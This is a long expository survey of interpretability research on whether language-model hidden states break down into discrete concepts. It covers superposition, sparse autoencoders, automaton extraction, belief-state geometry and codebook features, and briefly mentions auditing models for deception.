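# Do the Hidden States of Language Models Break Down into a Finite Set of Discrete Concepts?

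## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. The text consists of discrete symbols from a fixed vocabulary, but the model processes it by doing arithmetic on long lists of real numbers, which can change by very small amounts. People seldom mention these numbers when they explain what a model does. They say that it recognised a sentence as French or treated a noun as plural, and "French" and "plural" name separate, countable things. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks, have spent years investigating whether such words match anything in the arithmetic, and whether a finite list of them could cover all of it.

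### From a sentence to a hidden state

A language model given the French sentence "Les magasins ferment mardi" ("The shops close on Tuesday") first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The lookup ignores context, so "ferment" gets the same vector here as in an English sentence about grapes.

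The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers pass information to one another. Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Parts of a layer called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and in models of this kind only from earlier tokens to later ones. At "ferment", a head can bring in information from "Les magasins", which can shift the sum towards the French verb for closing and away from anything to do with yeast. After the last layer, another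 linear map turns the vector at "ferment" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. In a good model, "mardi" and the other days of the week each get a fair share of the probability.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. A model with 50 layers produces 200 of them for a four-token text. Each contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. No single number in the residual stream has to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and add to it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Anyone trying to find units of meaning therefore has to look for directions, shapes or regions in the space. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast with text, describing how a sequence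 of tokens becomes a trajectory through a continuous space, which the model projects back onto the vocabulary only at the end.

### Three different claims

Someone who holds that hidden states break down into finitely many discrete concepts may mean any of three things.

On the *region reading*, hidden states fall into finitely many separate regions, each standing for a category. The hidden state at "magasins" would lie in a region for, say, French plural nouns, and its exact place inside the region would not matter. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) collect a model's hidden states without changing its weights and learn a codebook for them, a finite list of vectors that they treat as concepts. Across 12 dataset-model pairs, the codebook performed about as well as ordinary clustering methods. This makes it a useful tool but doesn't establish the region reading,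 since any cloud of points can be divided into cells, even a uniform one. For the region reading to hold, the borders between cells must run through empty space, or at least make a difference to the model's output.

On the *dictionary reading*, every hidden state is a sum of a few features drawn from one finite list. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, on the usual account by a direction in the space. The state at "magasins" might be the sum of a vector for French, one for plural, one for shops and a few more. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the bare form, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector c for each concept present. Most versions also allow for strength:

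h ≈ b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each w is the direction of one feature, and each x is the strength of that feature in this hidden state. Nearly all the x's are zero in any one hidden state.

The third claim is that each concept's values are discrete rather than graded. For example, a French noun is singular or plural, and a day of the week is one of seven. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a variable with a finite number of values, such as tense or plurality. It then derives that hidden states approximate a linear mixture of log-probabilities, the logarithms of how likely each value is given the text so far. Because likelihood comes in degrees, a hidden state could represent a discrete concept with graded values. For example, the word "ferment" at the start of a text could be French or English, and a hidden state could record any balance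 between the two languages even if every text in the world were entirely in one or the other.

The difference between regions and a dictionary is easiest to see by counting. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) borrow an example from neuroscience with sixteen items that come in four shapes and four colours. A network could use sixteen neurons, one for each item, or it could use eight, four for shape and four for colour, and describe each item as a combination. The gap is much larger with 100 features that are each either on or off, because they allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If each combination had its own region, inspecting them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, while a dictionary of the features would have only 100 entries.

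If at most five of the 100 features can be active at once, the number of combinations drops to about 79 million. But dictionaries for real models have far more than 100 entries, and a million features with 50 active at a time allow more than 10²³⁵ combinations. If the strengths can also vary smoothly, the number of combinations is infinite, even though the list of features is the same length. A finite list of features therefore does not provide a manageable list of regions. Separate regions also need not be made of features, since a model could keep seven well-separated clumps for the days of the week without any of them being a sum of simpler parts.

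In some senses of "finite", the answer is trivially yes. Computers store numbers with limited precision. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if each of m coordinates lies between −R and R, and values can be told apart only when they differ by at least δ, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable vectors. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, the maximum is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of inputs of bounded length is also finite. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand tokens, and each text produces one fixed set of hidden states. Both limits apply equally to an untrained network with random weights. A finite list of concepts is interesting only if it is vastly shorter than the list of possible inputs and still works on text that wasn't used to create it.

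### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The dictionary reading grew out of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* made the term popular. The best-known support for the hypothesis is older and comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument for it is that most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if that feature has its own direction.

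*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some of the features a model uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form probably false. The dictionary reading requires the strong form, and also requires that the list of directions be finite and that each hidden state use only a few of them. Neither form implies that features are either on or off, since a feature's strength x can take any value.

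A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model must deal with far more things than that, since people's names alone would exceed this number. Superposition is a proposed solution in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, because each feature that is present makes others look slightly present too.

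Shi and colleagues work through a small case in which two features share a single number. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first contributes +1 and the second −1. Reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is on. If each feature is on 1% of the time, both are on once in 10,000 cases, and this method recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. With three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, each can be recovered perfectly when it is on alone. But all three at equal strength add up to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is on. So even if the features are real, some combinations of them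 may be impossible to distinguish.

At least small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

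In a toy network one knows the features in advance. In a real one they have to come out of the hidden states, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces how work on superposition led to a tool for this job, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the hidden states of the first as sums of a few vectors from a large list. For a hidden state h it computes a strength for each entry i on the list, and then a reconstruction ĥ:

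xᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

ĥ = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Training adjusts the vectors e and w and the constants a and b, over a very large sample of hidden states, to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries in use, and the number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter sum. The vectors w must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every x and stretching every w. Without the penalty, one could mix all the vectors on the list together, undo the mixing in the strengths, and get an equally good reconstruction from a completely different list. According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sparsity reduces this freedom but does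 not generally remove it.

Each entry on the trained list is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. The researcher chooses the list's length, n, before training, so an SAE returns a finite list whatever the hidden states look like. The existence of the list is therefore not evidence for the dictionary reading.

One way to get evidence is steering, which means changing a hidden state during a run and observing how the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

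### The hope of checking every feature

Much of the interest in a complete list comes from safety research. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive. Testing prompts cannot establish this, since the behaviour may appear only on a prompt that nobody tried. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could make claims about all of them, and so cover dangers that nobody had thought of. The paper calls this hope "enumerative safety".

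A model that can follow the plot of a thriller has to represent deception somehow, so finding a feature for deception proves little about whether the model itself deceives. The paper suggests a subtler claim, that no feature for deception takes part in certain specified computations. Even this depends on the dictionary reading being true and the list of features being complete, because a missing feature could be the dangerous one. The region reading would be little help by itself, because nobody can audit 10³⁰ regions.

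### What makes a claim testable

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers in their survey assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey lists several, including a circular arrangement for the days of the week. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are directions, so a defender can reply that any counterexample was never one of them. New models also keep replacing old ones, and a result about one model may not hold for the next.

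They propose replacing the general question with claims that specify the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerated error, which can be tested. Their best example is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Those researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a hidden state, to find out what was on each square. Probes for "black" and "white" were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Only the description of the feature had changed. The dataset can matter just as much. One set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

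A testable claim must also state whether it concerns the presence of information or its use. High accuracy from a linear probe shows that the information is present in a form that a linear map can extract, but it takes an intervention to show that the model's later layers use it. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent. In the example of two features sharing one number, a linear probe does badly even though a slightly more complex probe recovers the information almost perfectly.

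### Six tests

The three claims lead to different predictions, and six tests help to tell them apart.

*Occupancy* concerns whether the gaps between supposed units are empty. To test this, one collects many hidden states and checks how many fall between the groups. On the region reading, few or none should. The result depends heavily on the choice of text, since a gap between French and English may fill up once the sample includes text by people who switch languages mid-sentence.

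A *sensitivity* test changes a hidden state gradually and tracks how the model's output responds. If the units are discrete in their effects, the output should hardly change for a while and then change abruptly. The result can differ from that of the occupancy test, because hidden states may be spread evenly over a region where the output still changes abruptly.

To test *causal use*, the experimenter changes the supposed unit and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. At "magasins", the model should predict the plural verb "ferment" as the next word. If the experimenter replaces the plural part of the hidden state with a singular one, a model that uses this part should now prefer the singular "ferme" and should still continue in French about shops.

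*Reproducibility* means getting the same units again from a different random start, a different sample of text or a longer list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that broad features may split into narrower ones in a larger SAE, so it is unclear whether researchers are discovering features or creating them. If two careful runs on one model return different lists, the lists depend partly on the method.

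*Completeness* is about how much of a hidden state the units leave out. Any decomposition can be made exact by adding a residual that contains whatever the units miss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for instance, writes a hidden state as the exact sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The useful measures are therefore the size of the residual and how much the model's predictions worsen when one removes it. A list of units can also be complete but uninformative since, as Smith points out, a large enough SAE could keep one entry for every hidden state in its training data.

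Finally, *interpretability* requires that a person can say what a unit stands for and use that description to predict when it will be active on new text. The other tests don't guarantee this. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which has a definite function in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model contains units like that, they could be discrete, reproducible and causally important, but a safety auditor with the complete list of units still wouldn't know which ones to worry about.

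## Networks trained on sequences from a known finite machine

Nobody has a true list of the concepts behind French or English, so researchers can't check a list recovered from a language model against one. They can avoid this problem by training a network on sequences from a machine they built with a known, finite number of states. If hidden states ever break down into finitely many discrete units, they should do so in such a network.

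### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

The earliest tests used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state after each one. A deterministic finite automaton works the same way but has a finite list of states. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for every pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. For example, an automaton that checks that a string of 0s and 1s never contains three 0s in a row needs four states: one for strings that don't end in 0, one for strings that end in a single 0, one for strings that end in two 0s, and a rejecting state that it enters after three 0s in a row and never leaves.

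Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to recover such tables from trained networks. They plotted the hidden states of a four-neuron network that had learned the three-zeros rule, saw that the points formed clumps, and guessed that the clumps were the states of an automaton. Their procedure divides the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which splits the space of N neurons into qᴺ cells. It starts from the cell that contains the initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol, and records the cell of the resulting hidden state. Each new cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the search continues from the first hidden state that landed there. The search stops when every state has a transition for every symbol, and a standard algorithm then merges states that accept the same strings. In a worked example with two neurons and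 q = 3, the search reached six of the nine cells, and the resulting automaton accepted exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

The extracted automaton depends on q. From one network trained on a language with a ten-state automaton, Omlin and Giles extracted different automata at q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly, but only the smallest, from q = 3, was the true one. They then repeated the extraction with 25 networks and tested on random strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks misclassified 4.59% of these test strings, while the smallest automaton that fitted the training strings misclassified 0.02%. An automaton that is right where the network is wrong doesn't describe the network accurately, though it may be an excellent guess at the language. Omlin and Giles attributed the networks' errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get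 longer.

Such instability can send two hidden states in the same cell to different cells on the same symbol. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes this conflict as a general hazard of extraction by clustering. A finer grid doesn't always help, and for some networks any finite state table is an artifact of the grid. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen ran one such network, with three units, from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states that the network visits.

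Conversely, Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space like the smallest automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that the computation has to be robust, and that each state of the automaton then has its own closed region, separate from the others. From every point in a region, a given symbol must lead into the region of the correct next state. The theorem therefore proves the region reading for such networks.

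Training can produce these regions without a grid. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), the hidden states of networks trained with noise in their neurons formed separate clusters, and the networks moved between clusters as an automaton moves between states. Noise obscures small differences between hidden states, so a network trained with it cannot rely on those differences. A more direct method is to restrict hidden states to a finite list of codes.

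*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) replaces the fixed grid with a method based on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about whether particular strings belong to a language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The network's classification of a string answers the first kind of query. To check a proposed automaton, the method compares it with a rough partition of the hidden states, which starts as a single cell. When the two disagree about a string, the method uses the network's classification to determine which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample, and if the partition is too coarse, the method splits a cell. The final automaton therefore contains only states that some string requires.

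Weiss and colleagues' method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on random languages, and the extraction recovered the target language exactly for 36 of them. On networks of this kind, the older grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds even at q = 2, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells for 50 neurons. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) later extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars as well.

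No finite automaton can check balanced parentheses at every depth, and the automata extracted from networks trained on this task were correct only up to depth eight. The extraction method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,000 training strings correctly. Another network classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy in training and testing, yet accepted "25.net". A 134-state automaton proposed for that network did little better than chance on the training strings. A perfect test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a finite machine. Even a successful extraction mainly shows that an automaton classifies strings as the network does, and the hidden states could still vary a great deal within each cell.

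### When the tokens do not reveal the state

In all these languages, someone who knows the automaton and has read the string so far knows exactly which state the automaton is in. Ordinary text is seldom so clear. For example, a sentence that begins with "ferment" may be French or English.

A hidden Markov model is a finite machine with this kind of ambiguity. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

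Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a machine called Mess3, with three states and the tokens A, B and C. Its matrices amount to a simple rule. The machine stays where it is with a probability of 90% and moves to each of the other two states with a probability of 5%. It then emits the letter that goes with its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. The matrix for A is:

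| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85. The matrices for B and C follow the same pattern, with the large entry at state 2 for B and state 3 for C.

An ideal observer who knows these matrices holds a belief state, which is a probability for each of the three states. After each token the observer multiplies the belief, written as a row of numbers, by the matrix for that token, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

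new belief = (old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾) ÷ (sum of the entries of old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose the text is A, B, A, and the observer starts with no idea of the state.

| Token | Belief before | After multiplying | Sum | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.2833, 0.0250, 0.0250) | 0.3333 | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| B | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085) | 0.1632 | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
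| A | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | (0.2991, 0.0415, 0.0071) | 0.3477 | (0.860, 0.119, 0.020) |

Each row's sum is the probability the observer gave to that token just before seeing it. After the B, state 2 is the best guess, but state 1 remains quite likely because the B could have been one of state 1's rarer letters. The final belief is close to the one after the first A, except that the earlier B has made state 2 much more likely than state 3.

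Because of these traces, three states can produce infinitely many beliefs. In a text made up only of As, the probability of state 1 goes from 0.850 to 0.975, 0.988 and 0.989, and keeps rising towards a limit of about 0.9893 without reaching it, so each further A produces a new belief. The possible beliefs can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted one, pulled towards the corner for that token's state. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every order, produces a fractal.

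For some machines, an observer can hold only a finite number of different beliefs about the machine's state. Shai and colleagues also used a five-state machine that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this machine can hold 36 different beliefs.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on only the letters of Mess3 text. The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They then ran every possible input through it, recorded the hidden states at the last layer, and computed the ideal belief for each input. They used linear regression to find the linear map that best turned hidden states into beliefs. The mapped hidden states formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle, and their mean squared error relative to the ideal beliefs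 was about 0.0004.

The fractal does not appear to be an artefact of the regression, even though a regression on 64 numbers has a lot of freedom. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

There are only 88,572 possible texts of up to ten tokens, but the number roughly triples with each added token, while the machine still has three states. Assigning each hidden state to one of three regions would discard most of the information the observer needs. State 2 is the best guess after both "A, B" and "B, B", but the odds for the next letter differ. Discrete causes therefore don't imply discrete hidden states, because good prediction requires a probability for each cause. Similarly, when a text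 leaves open whether a meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday, a language model needs a probability for each day.

The dictionary reading fits this experiment better than the region reading does. A belief is a weighted sum of three corners, so three directions with variable strengths could describe it. But the sum isn't sparse, because all three probabilities stay above zero after every token.

The five-state machine was used to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction. Many of the 36 beliefs imply the same odds for the next bit and differ only in the odds for later bits. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the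 hidden states of all layers, so a list of units from any one layer would have been incomplete.

These experiments show that the beliefs can be read from the network's hidden states, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes its predictions by updating these beliefs. Their machines had at most five states, and they point out that for natural language, giving every state its own dimension would take far more dimensions than the residual stream has.

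A network can use fewer dimensions by tracking separate causes individually. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the text showed that there were five. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. Tracking every combination of the five would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, and each process had roughly its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger models with enough room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

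The networks still tended to track the five processes separately when doing so made predictions worse. Replacing some tokens with random ones makes the beliefs about the processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks' hidden states nevertheless shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and at high noise levels they later expanded again. This partly supports the dictionary reading, because the hidden state is a sum of contributions from a short, fixed list of parts. But each part is a position in a plane, so describing it takes more than one direction.

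### Discrete concepts and their log-probabilities

*Concept Component Analysis* derives its formula for hidden states, a mixture of log-probabilities, from the assumption that discrete concepts z₁, z₂, … generate both a text x and the token that follows it. Under certain conditions, the vector f(x) from which the model computes its next-token scores is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

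The brackets contain a column vector with one entry for every value of every concept, A is a matrix that mixes these entries, and b is a constant vector.

The derivation assumes that the next token depends on the text only through the concepts, and that the model's predictions match the true probabilities. It also requires three conditions. The vocabulary must be diverse enough for the differences between the tokens' output vectors to span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy in practice. The text must almost completely determine the concepts. The distribution of concepts given the next token must be nearly the same for every token.

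The condition on uncertainty is demanding. It fails for "Ferment" at the start of a text and for Mess3, where even an endless run of As leaves about 1% doubt. The requirement that tokens imply similar concepts is hard to reconcile with pairs like "is" and "are", which imply very different things about number. The theorem is best read as describing an idealised model.

Even so, near-certainty does not make the hidden states discrete. If the probability that a noun is singular falls from 1% to 0.01%, the probability that it is plural rises by less than one percentage point. But the natural logarithm of the "singular" probability drops from −4.6 to −9.2, and the hidden state moves accordingly. In the Mess3 experiment, by contrast, hidden states mapped linearly onto the probabilities themselves. No linear map turns logarithms into probabilities over their whole range, so the two descriptions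 cannot both be exact for the same hidden states.

### Beliefs in natural-looking text and pretrained models

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at each token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same at each step and otherwise switched to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch on the text alone. A linear map from this model's hidden states recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the correct direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

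Much of this score doesn't depend on learning how the machine moves, since a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among all eight reached 0.41 on the same documents. The two models differed more clearly in their centroids, the average hidden states for each direction. Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, so that traces of a neighbouring state could not blur the averages. A ring in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the centroids, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while the correct order had no such advantage in the control model. The model had learned eight discrete states and arranged them by which ones tend to follow each other, which a plain list of eight categories would leave out.

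In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve to Llama-3.2-1B, a model that had not been trained for this task. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the hidden states lay along a smooth, bent path. A classifier could tell the nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. A classifier trained on two neighbouring means performed worse the further along the path they applied it, as one would expect if the path bends.

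They also edited the hidden states directly. Adding half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 to a hidden state for 300 should centre the predictions on 500. This shifted the centre but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving the hidden state along the bent path instead kept the spread close to its original value. The position on the path therefore affects the output.

A mean is a continuous quantity, so a continuous path is less surprising here than in Mess3. A closer parallel to Mess3 is a test in which the text had only two sources. The first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution centred on 300 and the rest from one centred on 700. After the switch, the centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The hidden states moved from the region where they had settled for the first source to the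 region for the second, passing through positions that matched neither.

Sarfati and colleagues also varied the mean and the spread together. They could not rebuild the resulting surface of hidden states by adding a contribution for the mean to one for the spread, which is evidence against a dictionary with one part for each. They worked with lists of numbers and leave open whether beliefs about ordinary prose have a similar shape.

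## Forcing hidden states into a finite set of codes

The usual way to make a network's hidden states discrete is vector quantization, which replaces each hidden state with the nearest vector from a finite set before the next part of the network receives it. The set is called a codebook, and its vectors are called codes. Training adjusts the codes and the network together, so the network learns to do its task with its hidden states restricted to these codes.

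### Rounding to the nearest code

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers and the codebook has four codes: A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (−2, 0) and D = (0, −2). The squared distances from the hidden state (1.5, 1) to the codes are 1.25, 3.25, 13.25 and 11.25, so the nearest code, A, replaces it. A also replaces (3, −1), which is 2.5 away from the first hidden state, so later layers receive the same vector for both. The hidden states (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) are only 0.14 apart, but they become A and B, which are 2.8 apart. The four codes divide the plane into four regions, so the region reading is true of the rounded hidden states by construction.

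During training, each code moves towards the hidden states it replaces. If A has replaced (1.5, 1) and (3, −1), it moves towards their average, (2.25, 0). Training the rest of the network is harder, because a slight change to a hidden state usually leaves the chosen code the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the network. A common solution, the straight-through estimator, computes the adjustments as if the rounding step had copied its input.

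The network can also pick several codes and add them. The two codes closest in direction to (1.5, 1) are A and B, which add up to (2, 2). Adding codes this way is a version of the dictionary reading in which every strength is either 0 or 1.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, used such sums in transformers while other groups were training early sparse autoencoders on language models. They inserted codebooks into trained models, then continued training all the weights. Each codebook, usually with 10,000 codes, compares its input a with every code c by cosine similarity, (a · c) ÷ (|a||c|), which depends on direction but not length. It then outputs the sum of the k most similar codes.

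The researchers placed codebooks on the outputs of attention heads, of feedforward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token position separately), or of both. These outputs are added to the residual stream, which has no codebook itself. If both have codebooks, the residual stream is exactly a token embedding plus a sum of codes. If only the attention heads have them, the feedforward blocks still add unrounded vectors.

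Choosing one code out of 10,000 conveys at most 14 bits, and choosing eight conveys 91. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. To let more information through, Tamkin and colleagues gave each attention head its own codebook. With 16 heads and eight codes per head, a layer can produce more than 10⁴³⁸ combinations. For the feedforward blocks, they found that choosing more codes brought diminishing returns, so they split the vector into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own codebook.

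The table shows results for a model with 24 layers and 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The bit counts come from applying their formula to codebooks of the default size. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Codebooks in each layer | Maximum bits per layer | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
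| None | 16,384 | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Feedforward: 1 codebook, 100 codes active | 804 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Attention: 16 codebooks, 8 codes active in each | 1,456 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Attention: 16 codebooks, 64 codes active in each | about 8,900 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Feedforward: 16 codebooks, 64 codes active in each | about 8,900 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

The version with eight codes per head, which Tamkin and colleagues studied most closely, did about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The two best versions can transmit over half as many bits as the unrounded vector, so they do not restrict information very tightly. Rounding did less harm in a one-layer model of children's stories. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% with codebooks on the attention heads, and did not fall at all with 100 codes active in the feedforward block.

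To check codes against known states, they built a machine with 100 states, each leading to one of ten randomly chosen successors with equal probability. The text gives each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. Unlike with the Mess3 machine, a reader who has seen both digits knows the state. They trained a four-layer transformer with one active code per codebook and found codes for particular states, such as one that was active on the second digit of 40. When such a code was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neurons reached 70.5% when compared at the same number of detected occurrences. Each feedforward layer had only 128 neurons, yet the codes covered the states and many of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the next digit.

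When the experimenters replaced the codes in the feedforward layers with those for another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. Replacing the codes in only one layer had much less effect. Some states shared a code in later layers, and these tended to have similar predictions for the next digit.

In the language models, they found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, and units of area. They also looked for topic codes, which stayed active through most of a passage, and switched them on by hand at every token. In one version, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in its attention head. This raised the share of texts that mentioned video games from 2.5% to 55%, and the share that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%. In another version, copies of the topic code replaced all eight, which raised the shares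 to 75% for video games and 95% for football. The criterion for video games was loose, since any text containing "game" counted.

In normal operation the eight active codes are always different, so eight copies of one code never occur. The stronger intervention in effect raised one feature to eight times its usual strength. The most effective control therefore depended on a feature's strength, even though the model was built from codes that are either on or off.

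### What the lost accuracy may contain

A loss of four percentage points in accuracy may not be minor, because a small loss can hide a much larger decline in the text a network generates. In the network whose codes matched the states of the 100-state machine so well, rounding reduced next-digit accuracy only from 46.4% to 45.3%. But the share of legal transitions in its generated text fell from 96.8% to 63.7%. With 128 active codes per codebook, the share recovered to 95.8%, but a sum of 128 codes is not a sparse description of a vector with 128 numbers.

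Some of what rounding removes may be graded information. In Mess3, a network with just one code for "probably state 2" would have to predict the same probabilities after "A, B" as after "B, B". Its accuracy would not drop, because B is the most likely next letter either way, but its probabilities would be wrong. Loss therefore measures what rounding removes better than accuracy does.

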